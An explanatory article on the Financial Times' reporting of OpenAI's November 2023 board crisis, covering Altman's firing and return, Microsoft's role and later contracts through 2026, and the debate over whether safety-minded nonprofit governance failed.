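# Financial Times reporting on OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis

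## OpenAI's structure and the FT's account of the firing and return

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had fired him were due to leave. The Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, covered the affair from the first hours, relying heavily on unnamed investors, staff and at least one person close to the board. These sources mattered more than usual because the directors explained almost nothing in public.

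### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Pursuing the mission turned out to require billions of dollars of computing, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit's board. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and anything above it went to the non-profit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their stake. Investors signed papers accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

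Only OpenAI's board could choose its members. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of directors could add or remove directors, which left the board "answerable only to itself", according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

OpenAI's board had six directors in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, the chairman and president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The BBC explained in *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* that four votes made a majority, so four people could remove the chief executive. Three other directors had left before then,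 and if they had stayed, four votes would not have been enough.

Investors did have informal power. They could withhold future funding, Fortune (2023) noted, and Microsoft, the largest investor, could withhold the computing power OpenAI ran on. This arrangement lasted until October 2025, when a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholder returns) replaced the subsidiary, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

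### Five days in November

The FT's fullest account of the weekend is a long reconstruction that The Irish Times carried under licence as *‘I’ve never seen anything like this’*. According to that account, Sutskever told Altman late on Thursday that the board wanted to talk to him at noon the next day. The directors told only Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in advance, because they wanted her as interim chief executive. At noon on Friday, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley met Altman on a Google Meet call and fired him.

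Altman had less warning in the version the Honolulu Star-Advertiser printed as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. In that version, he logged in from a Las Vegas hotel for a meeting with Sutskever and found the three outside directors on the call too. The accounts agree on the time and who was present, but differ on whether Altman knew beforehand that he was meeting the board, and so on how much of an ambush it was.

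The first FT news flash carried little beyond the directors' own statement. The paper's first-night analysis, *OpenAI schism leads to Sam Altman's ousting*, added Brockman's account, taken from his posts on X, that the call came with no warning and only 30 minutes before the public announcement. Microsoft heard minutes before the public. The directors had also removed Brockman as chair while announcing that he would stay at the company, but he quit less than four hours later. Three senior researchers resigned the same night.

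By Saturday investors were pressing for a reversal, led by the two largest, Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, publicly offered to fund whatever Altman did next, which made a mass exit of staff seem more plausible. Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and employees, including some top executives, replied with heart emojis. One investor described a vigil at the San Francisco office: "Everyone was in, but no one was working." Some of the people pushing for Altman's return expected a deal by that night.

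Talks over Altman's return continued into Sunday, with Altman demanding that the board resign as a condition. An investor told the FT that the directors could either stand by the firing and risk the collapse of the company, and with it their hope of building safe AI, or bring Altman back and accept a board more loyal to him. An informal deadline passed in the late afternoon. That night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs.

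On Monday, staff wrote to the board that the directors had "undermined our mission and company" by the way they had fired Altman and demoted Brockman. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless every current director resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors. Sutskever signed the letter, having already apologised on X for his part in the firing. People familiar with the situation told the FT that before he apologised, staff had pressed him over the weekend to change sides.

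The FT reported, in a story that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, that venture capitalists were exploring ways to force the board to reverse itself. A person at one fund said "legal action could come as soon as tomorrow" but did not specify what form it would take. It is hard to see how investors could have made a strong claim, since they had signed documents that ranked the charter above their returns, and the bylaws gave the majority its power over the board. The threat still put some pressure on the board, whether or not a court would have upheld it, because four individuals would have had to defend themselves against people with more resources.

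The remaining three directors held out through Monday. They were ready to test whether employees would really leave, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations, but they never had to. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the Financial Times reported, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return under a new initial board: Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo.

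### Why the signature counts differ

The FT's stories give several different totals for the number of staff who signed the letter. The first report, *Majority of OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* (2023), gave more than 500 of 770 employees, or about 65 per cent. Fox Business's *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* gave the same number. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* gave more than 700, also on Monday. By the end of that day, the FT's count was 747 of 770.

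The figures differ because people kept signing the letter, and each story used the count from a different hour. The "97 per cent" in the FT's reconstruction is the count of 747 out of 770 expressed as a percentage. "More than 95 per cent", in the report on Altman's return, is a looser rounding. A later FT figure, all but 20, comes to about 750 if the headcount was still 770.

An earlier edition of the reconstruction, headed *Board battles over OpenAI's future exposed by Sam Altman sacking*, stopped at Sunday night and did not mention the letter. Editors later added the 97 per cent figure and the deal, but kept the closing quotation from a partner at a venture firm, "I've never seen anything like this". The partner was originally reacting to "the weekend's events", but in the later edition the quotation follows Altman's return and looks like a comment on the whole affair.

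The FT's first story on the employees' letter also reported that Thrive was about to lead a purchase of up to $1bn of employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86bn. The firing had put that sale in doubt, and a person with knowledge of the situation told the FT that it could still go ahead if Altman came back. Many signatories therefore had a financial stake in his return, as well as a standing job offer if the threat failed. Their loyalty to Altman could still have been sincere, and plenty of them had presumably come to OpenAI to work for him. But near-unanimity under those conditions is weak evidence that the directors were wrong about Altman's candour, which most employees were in no position to judge.

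### What the departing directors got

The letter had demanded that every director leave, but one, D'Angelo, stayed. He had voted to fire Altman and now sat on the three-person board that would supervise him. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at that stage.

The directors also got an inquiry. Altman and Taylor set out the final terms to staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, where Taylor promised that an independent committee of the board would oversee a review of the recent events. Taylor and Summers formed that committee and in December chose two WilmerHale lawyers to conduct the review. Sutskever lost his board seat, and Altman wrote that the two were still discussing how he might continue at OpenAI. Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for "a huge amount of effort" in reaching the settlement and added that the company had not lost a single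 employee. The three researchers who resigned on the first night had come back.

The four directors who fired the chief executive on Friday failed to replace him. He returned to the job, and three of them lost their seats. The outcome was still a partial success for those three, because investors had expected on Sunday that the board would be rebuilt for loyalty to him.

The directors said very little in public throughout the crisis. People trying to reverse the firing told the FT they were surprised that the board had made no effort to win support for it, inside the company or outside. The silence plainly hurt the directors, because staff and investors had to choose sides over a weekend and only one side was making its case. The threat of a lawsuit probably explains part of the silence, since lawyers could have used a detailed public accusation against Altman. Once the settlement included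 a review, the directors also had a reason to leave the evidence to the reviewers.

### The reasons, as reported that week

The directors briefly explained their decision in a statement that OpenAI published on 17 November 2023. They wrote that they had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered their ability to do their job. They gave no example.

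On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision to fire Altman had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with how OpenAI handled its finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Axios published the full memo in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). The FT had also seen the memo, and its article *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ousted over ‘breakdown in communication’, memo says* credited Axios with reporting it first.

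The memo greatly helped Altman's supporters, who took it to mean that he had done nothing seriously wrong. It needs to be treated with some care as evidence, though, because Lightcap was not a director. He wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that he and his colleagues had been talking to the board to understand it. He was passing on what he had gathered within a day, in a message meant to calm frightened staff. His phrase "breakdown in communication" was also a neutral description of what the directors had presented as Altman's own failure to be candid. The FT observed in its reconstruction that Lightcap appeared to put an equal part of the blame on the four directors.

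In the same FT story on the memo, one person with knowledge of the situation described concern on the board about Altman's efforts to raise as much as $100bn from Middle Eastern investors and SoftBank's founder Masayoshi Son for a new AI chip company. The company would compete with the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. The reconstruction put the sum at "tens of billions" and explained that a director might be concerned because the venture would make the chips that OpenAI's models needed, so Altman could end up with interests on both sides of a deal. Neither story established that this led to the firing, and the reconstruction stated that the trigger was still unclear.

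People familiar with the matter also told the FT of a widening split between those who wanted to release products quickly and those who put safety ahead of speed. In an interview with the paper the month before, Toner said she thought the executives of AI companies mostly took the risks seriously, but that they also stood to profit, and that good intentions should not be the main safeguard. She wanted oversight from regulators and the public as well as from company boards. She was talking about the industry in general, but a director who sees her job as providing outside oversight will object strongly if she decides the chief executive is not telling her the truth.

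The clearest account of the board's thinking came on Monday from a person with direct knowledge of the decision, who told the FT that Altman had become "impossible to oversee". "There was no one big problem," the person said. "The board reached the point where they couldn't believe what Sam told them." The FT also cited a source who said trust had been lost after several instances of obfuscation. This source denied that progress in OpenAI's research had caused the firing, contrary to a theory then spreading in the press that tied it to Q*, an internal OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning.

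These accounts fit together better than they may seem to. If the complaint was an accumulation of small evasions, "not consistently candid" is a fair summary of it, and there would have been no single scandal for Lightcap to find. It also helps to explain why the directors struggled to make their case. A pattern of that kind takes documents and examples to prove, and they offered none that week. (Fuller evidence came out later and belongs to the debate over OpenAI's governance.)

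### Unnamed and conflicting sources

The FT's sources disagreed most openly about safety. In Monday's story on the staff letter, people familiar with the matter attributed the firing to concerns about Altman's commitment to OpenAI's mission of safe and beneficial AI. The same story quoted Shear's denial: "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety." He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's products. Platformer quoted the same denial in *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

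The FT printed both Shear's account and that of the unnamed sources without choosing between them, but it gave readers enough information to weigh them. Shear spoke under his own name, but he had held the job for about a day, had not been part of the decision, and was trying to hold together a company whose staff were threatening to leave. The unnamed sources may have known more, but readers could not check their motives. Both claims could be true, because Shear ruled out a *specific* disagreement, and a board can distrust a chief executive's reports about safety, among other things, without disagreeing with him over a particular product.

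A disputed report about Anthropic, a rival AI company, is harder to assess. OpenAI's directors reportedly approached Anthropic during the crisis about a deal that could have led to a merger, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly declined to negotiate. Only the directors, Amodei and their advisers could have known this first-hand, and most of them had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman's supporters saw an approach to a competitor as evidence that the board was willing to give the company away. The directors could have pointed to the charter, since OpenAI had written in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values in order to avoid a race. "Approach" could also mean anything from a formal proposal to one exploratory phone call, so two honest sources could disagree about whether it happened. The safe reading is that some contact was reported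 and its seriousness was disputed. The FT story on the board's resistance, which The Irish Times carried, includes a smaller claim that is much easier to accept, that OpenAI customers who wanted a fallback were contacting Anthropic and another AI company, Cohere. The FT cited people with direct knowledge for that claim.

When reading the rest of the coverage, it helps to count the people quoted instead of the articles. The "no one big problem" quotation appears in Monday's news story, from "a person with direct knowledge of the board's decision", and again in the reconstruction, from "someone with direct knowledge of the OpenAI board's thinking". The quotation is identical in both, so it almost certainly comes from one person, and the second appearance adds no confirmation.

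Investors, nearly all of whom wanted Altman back, supplied the FT's scene at the office, its account of the directors' dilemma and much of its description of the mood that weekend. The FT's own wording sometimes favoured Altman too. Monday's story called the firing "a botched boardroom coup" and the staff revolt a "counter-coup". "Botched" is fair enough, but the directors had used a power that OpenAI's bylaws gave them.

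## Microsoft's role, from the firing to the 2026 contract

Microsoft had no seat on the board that fired Altman and no vote on its members, but it had invested heavily in OpenAI, supplied the cloud computers OpenAI ran on, and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. The FT's coverage of Microsoft is mostly about how far these ties could substitute for formal power, first during the crisis and then through more than two years of renegotiation.

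### What Microsoft knew and did

The Financial Times reported on the first night that Microsoft had a few minutes' warning and was given no explanation beyond the public statement. Later evidence broadly supports that timing. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported from court documents that Murati told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, about the firing by phone 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, reviewed both companies' internal documents and found in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the announcement and no part in the decision.

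Nadella first reassured customers that Microsoft still had full access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft pressed for Altman's return while preparing an alternative, and it was moving faster than the FT knew at the time. On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea", according to GeekWire. By that evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had papers ready to register a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., as soon as the state office opened on Monday. The FT called Sunday night's job offer a "bombshell", but Microsoft had been working on it for at least a day. On Tuesday morning Scott publicly extended the offer to any OpenAI employee who wanted to come.

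The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the letter threatening to leave. But the CMA also accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. That is a bigger role than "influential" suggests, since the staff could threaten to leave together only because Microsoft had offered to hire them all.

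### Why the job offer gave Microsoft leverage

In December 2023 the FT explained in *How Microsoft’s multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works* that Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, excluding any future AGI. "Microsoft is technically a competitor but has all the IP," a person familiar with the matter told the paper. A rival that hires away a company's staff normally has to start again without its code, models and research, but Altman and the staff could have carried on at Microsoft with much of the same technology. OpenAI's directors could therefore have kept legal control of the company and still lost most of its value.

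*How Microsoft’s reliance on OpenAI became a threat* (FT, 2023) reported that Microsoft also had not yet paid all of the $13bn it had committed, because part of it was due only when OpenAI met future commitments.

According to the same analysis, though, hiring everyone would have given Microsoft an expensive research unit with a very different culture, when it already had many of the benefits of OpenAI's work without owning the company. The hiring might also have drawn in regulators. A Google executive told the FT that if the staff rebuilt their models inside Microsoft, its Azure cloud platform would have exclusive access to them. Google competes with Azure, so the executive had an interest in saying this, but the concern was reasonable.

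Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25bn, a figure Nadella later confirmed in a deposition reported by GeekWire. The total was nearly twice Microsoft's whole commitment to OpenAI, and most of it would have gone to matching employees' pay and unvested equity. Nadella testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than watching them go to competitors. The best outcome for Microsoft was that the directors believed the offer and no employees needed to accept it.

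### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

Microsoft pushed this hard because it had built its AI products around one supplier. Nadella had told the FT earlier in 2023 that the two companies had developed a "mutual dependence". OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers, and Microsoft needed OpenAI's models for the services it was just starting to sell. Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the FT that the crisis had broken Microsoft's sales momentum and that many customers would now hesitate. Matt McIlwain, a partner at the venture firm Madrona, saw an opportunity for Amazon's cloud business, which worked with several AI companies.

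The FT also gave reasons to think Microsoft would come to depend less on OpenAI. Microsoft had begun to offer other companies' models and was developing smaller ones of its own, and much of the value of its Copilot assistants came from Microsoft's software rather than the underlying model. But relying less on OpenAI risked weakening one of Microsoft's main selling points, the close fit between OpenAI's models and Azure.

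Nadella's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, supports the FT's reading. GeekWire reported that he said Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and for its own researchers. In an internal email in April 2022, he had worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft, referring to the PC partnership from which Microsoft gained far more than IBM.

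### The observer seat and the choice of directors

On 29 November 2023 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board, according to an FT story carried by The Irish Times. The observer could attend meetings and hear what the directors heard, which was useful to Microsoft because it had just learned of the chief executive's firing from a phone call.

Microsoft took an observer seat rather than a full board seat, which everyone understood "would be a non-starter", a person close to the leadership's deliberations told the FT. Microsoft's executives worried that even an observer might attract regulators' attention, but decided they wanted a closer view of their investment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry*. The CMA found that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit's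 board, but that it never did so, and that the 2023 agreements left that right out. Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024.

Microsoft probably had more influence over the choice of directors than it got from its observer seat. On 21 November 2023, while negotiating his return, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith to ask what they thought of possible directors. An unredacted copy of the thread came out at the 2026 trial. GeekWire reported that Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

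Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof of Microsoft's hold over the charity. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored the suggestions. Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, since Smith called Larry Summers "too risky" and Summers joined anyway. But Altman was asking OpenAI's biggest investor to vet the directors who would supervise him, and the FT's reports that week did not mention it.

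### A share of profits, not a 49 per cent stake

The FT's December 2023 article on the alliance reported that Microsoft held no conventional shares in OpenAI. Microsoft had committed up to $13bn, including $10bn announced that January, partly in the form of data-centre infrastructure. In return, it had a right to up to 49 per cent of one subsidiary's profit, subject to a cap. The article corrected news reports from earlier in 2023 that had suggested Microsoft could end up owning 49 per cent of OpenAI, as well as the FT's own reference to "a significant minority stake" in its story on the observer seat.

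Someone with 49 per cent of a company's ordinary shares usually has votes and can keep earning for as long as the company does. Microsoft's right came with protections for its investment but no power to choose the board, and the payments it received would stop at the cap.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $1m could return at most $100m. Later investors had lower caps. The FT did not give Microsoft's cap in 2023, and it would be wrong to assume the 100-times figure, which would allow a return of $1.3tn on $13bn.

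A better figure comes from a January 2023 memo from Smith to Microsoft's board, disclosed at the trial, which projected a return of $92bn on the $13bn, about seven times the investment. According to GeekWire, a footnote provided for the sum to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) described the sum as a target, but the FT had reported in June 2025 that Microsoft received 20 per cent of OpenAI's *revenues* up to $92bn. The matching number suggests that $92bn was Microsoft's starting cap, though the public accounts do not establish whether it limited profit payments, revenue payments or both combined.

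### Why the wording mattered to regulators

In December 2023, days after UK officials said they might investigate the alliance, OpenAI changed its website's description of Microsoft from a "minority owner" to the holder of a "minority economic interest". OpenAI told the FT that this was a clarification and that the agreement had not changed. Microsoft said it did not own any portion of OpenAI.

In the United States, the distinction affected whether Microsoft had to report the investment. Companies normally notify the authorities before large acquisitions, but transactions involving non-profits are often exempt. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Microsoft had not reported the deal because it did not amount to control under US law.

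UK law depends much less on ownership. The CMA can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, and can review it again if that influence grows into "de facto control", the ability to decide that policy. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019. This helped Microsoft because the CMA was too late to review the 2019 deal and could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

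On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had not. It found that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own, but that OpenAI had sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests, including in finding new investors. It gave particular weight to changes announced in January 2025 that let OpenAI buy more computing power elsewhere, so the decision is limited evidence of Microsoft's position in November 2023. The CMA also stated that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns. It had asked for comments in December 2023 but formally opened the inquiry only the day before closing it. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported critics' suspicion that government pressure to favour economic growth had shaped the result.

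Other European authorities let the deal stand. In November 2023, Germany's regulator declined to review it because OpenAI did too little business in Germany, though the regulator thought Microsoft would gain material competitive influence. The European Commission found that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, as Groza notes in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*.

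The US inquiry has had no comparable ending. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) expressly did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The FTC was also examining Microsoft's wider business, and Fortune (2025) reported that its questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after deciding to invest in OpenAI. The FTC was still stepping up that investigation in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026).

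### The AGI clause

Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been created. The FT explained in *OpenAI seeks to unlock investment by ditching ‘AGI’ clause with Microsoft* on 6 December 2024 that the clause was meant to keep such a powerful technology under the non-profit's control and prevent its commercial misuse. The clause also made Microsoft's investment less valuable as OpenAI got closer to building AGI. The FT reported that OpenAI was discussing dropping it so that Microsoft would keep investing.

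The FT gave the definition of AGI from OpenAI's charter, but the contract may have used a different test. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison cited a report by The Information that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100bn. If that is right, the board had much less discretion than the FT's account implied, and Microsoft would lose access only once OpenAI could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

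By June 2025 the clause was part of a larger negotiation over OpenAI's plan to convert into a more conventional company, which required Microsoft's approval. *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks* (Criddle, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) reported that Microsoft was ready to halt the talks if the two sides could not agree on matters such as the size of its stake, for which proposals had ranged from 20 to 49 per cent. Microsoft would have remained OpenAI's partner under their existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030.

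OpenAI was under more time pressure because SoftBank could cut its planned $30bn investment by $10bn if the conversion was not complete by the end of the year. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, but its power to block the conversion gave it considerable bargaining power. The people who described Microsoft's readiness to leave also said that the two sides were meeting daily and hoped to agree, so the story was probably in part a bargaining message.

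The companies settled in October 2025 in a deal that left Microsoft with about 27 per cent of the new company. The deal weakened the AGI clause but did not remove it. An independent panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 whatever the panel decided. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft could still lose its exclusive rights, along with its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

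### The April 2026 contract

On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. The FT reported that they had scrapped the AGI clause, in a story that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*. Microsoft (2026) wrote that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but did not mention AGI in its announcement. Willison also took that phrase to mean that the clause had ended. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the FT that the company no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause.

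OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until 2030, including revenue from sales on rival clouds, but the total payments are now capped. The companies did not publish the cap. GeekWire cited a report by The Information that put it at $38bn, while a person familiar with the deal told the FT that the cap was likely to be annual. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue from selling OpenAI's technology.

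Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, though they must appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. This allowed OpenAI's $50bn arrangement with Amazon. The FT had reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over that arrangement, but it never took any, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company.

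The FT reported that Microsoft would retain a non-exclusive licence after 2032, which appears to be a slip. Microsoft, the better authority on its own contract, says the licence is already non-exclusive and runs through 2032. Until it expires, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products even if OpenAI builds AGI, which the original contract reserved for the charity.

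## The debate over whether safety-minded governance had failed

OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board in charge so that safety would come before profit, but the board lost a power struggle with staff and investors in less than a week. FT writers immediately began asking whether this form of governance had failed. Most of their commentary came out before the directors had explained why they fired Altman, and much of it assumed that they wanted to slow OpenAI down, an assumption that later evidence has weakened.

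### What the FT's commentators argued

The Financial Times gave its own view in an unsigned editorial, *OpenAI’s turbulent weekend*, while employees were still signing their letter to the board. The editorial accepted that the directors might have had good reasons for firing Altman, and said his plans for a chip business raised "glaring concerns" about conflicts of interest. But the directors had fired him for a lack of candour and then had not been candid with employees, investors or Microsoft. The FT argued that if AI is as transformative as its makers claim, the people in charge of it need exemplary integrity and competence, and that if they "cannot govern themselves, then they should expect to be governed".

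This argument holds whether Altman had misled his board or the board had nearly wrecked OpenAI without good cause. Outsiders could not tell which had happened. The FT looked to the AI safety institutes that the UK and US governments had promised. It also thought the affair had strengthened the case for moving AGI research to an international laboratory like Cern, the European particle physics centre.

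In *OpenAI/Microsoft*, the Financial Times' Lex column of short financial commentary focused on money. It compared the firing with two famous cases of companies destroying their own value: WeWork's failed listing, and the speech by Jack Ma that led to the suspension of the payments company Ant's listing. The people who did the damage at OpenAI had no financial interest in the company and could ignore its valuation, but they had to take Microsoft into account because OpenAI was losing money and relied on Microsoft for computing and cash. Lex also expected Emmett Shear, who had voiced concern about the speed of AI development, to steer OpenAI away from chasing revenue, but Altman returned before Shear could do so.

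The harshest piece was *The ‘AI doomers’ have lost this battle*, a guest column in the Financial Times by the technology analyst Benedict Evans. "Doomers" is a mocking name for people who think advanced AI could destroy humanity. Evans thought their fears were sincere. He described the firing as a coup by people who wanted to slow down against people who wanted to speed up, though both sides wanted to be careful. He wrote that the directors "did not know how power works", and that "failed coups often accelerate the thing that they were trying to prevent". He argued that AI would now spread faster and with less oversight, because companies that had built products on OpenAI's models were looking for alternatives, including open-source models that nobody controls.

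Richard Waters and John Thornhill gave more space to the directors' sympathisers in a long Financial Times feature, *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley*. They asked whether OpenAI's design was at fault or whether the crisis reflected a wider conflict in the industry. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told them that the board had the power "on paper" but that much of it seemed to lie with Altman personally, the employees and Microsoft. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, still wanted AI companies to try "thoughtful governance structures", but said the crisis had shown them to be "less robust than one would hope". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said OpenAI's founders had given in to the commercial impulse after recognising that it could lead to disaster. He thought that a sense of power and destiny, as well as money, was hard to resist.

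Tallinn and Ord disagreed about what to do next. Tallinn wanted much stronger national and international regulation, which is close to the FT's conclusion. Ord did not see governments doing anything, so he saw no alternative to companies like OpenAI holding themselves to something beyond profit.

### Effective altruism and long-termism

The feature explained the conflict partly through philosophy. Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, helped shape effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources. Long-termism, which grew out of it, is the view that today's decisions should take into account the interests of people far in the future. Long-termists want to prevent disasters that would stop future generations from being born, and many consider AI one of the most likely causes.

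Others used the connection to effective altruism to discredit the board. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" (Fortune, 2023). Elaine Moore, the deputy head of Lex, wrote in a Financial Times newsletter that enthusiasm for this "dubious concept" had made the board look weak. Moore added that the movement's most famous proponent, Sam Bankman-Fried, had just been convicted of fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ord answered in the feature that one bad politician does not prove liberalism dead.

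A more serious objection concerns long-termism itself. Future people vastly outnumber the living, so if everyone's interests count equally, theirs will always outweigh those of people alive today. Critics fear that someone could use this to justify subjugating the living. Russell replied that most long-termists give less weight to the interests of distant generations than to those of the living.

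This debate does little to explain the firing. The feature linked Toner and McCauley, two of the four directors who fired Altman, to effective altruism. They could not have removed him without the votes of Sutskever and D'Angelo, and their own connections to the movement are weak evidence of why they voted as they did.

### Safety against speed, or lost trust?

The FT's news reporters had heard both explanations that week, a split over safety and a collapse of trust in Altman. The Irish Times ran the FT's reconstruction with a subheading that attributed the "schism" to the "very different personalities and ambitions" of OpenAI's core group. The commentators mostly favoured the safety explanation.

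There were some grounds for seeing the firing as a dispute over safety. Toner had co-written a paper that implicitly criticised the release of ChatGPT for starting a race in which companies such as Google cut short their safety reviews. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the firing was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity. According to Platformer, some employees took this to mean that OpenAI had been moving too fast.

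Other grounds look weaker. The FT's editorial described a "safety tribe" and a "commercial tribe", borrowing Altman's word, but CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) traced the word to an email Altman sent to staff in 2019, four years before the firing. Evans relied on a report that a director had said shutting OpenAI down would be consistent with its mission, and interpreted this as "better safe than sorry". The claim came from the letter by staff who wanted the directors gone. Toner later said the remark was a response to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. If so, the remark is little evidence of why the directors fired Altman.

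Soon after leaving the board, Toner denied that it had fired Altman in a dispute over safety and speed. She wrote on X that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She had a reason to say so, since the other account made her look like a zealot. But the law firm WilmerHale, working for a committee of the board that replaced hers, reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that the firm attributed the firing to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Toner and the new board disagreed about almost everything else, which makes their shared account of this point more credible.

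Safety was still part of the dispute, though in a different way than the commentators described. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible to know how well they worked. Sutskever testified in 2026 that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI. A director can be content with a company's pace and still think it dangerous to rely on a chief executive whose safety reports may be false.

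This weakens Evans's argument in particular. The directors' failure may well have sped AI up, but if they were not trying to slow it down, that was not the outcome they had set out to prevent.

### Were the directors wrong about Altman?

People who say OpenAI's governance failed may be making one of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the directors misjudged Altman, that they judged him correctly but handled the firing badly, or that no board of this kind could have removed him.

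Toner gave her fullest public account of Altman's conduct in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years he had withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company, "in some cases outright lying to the board", Fortune (2024) reported. According to Toner, the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

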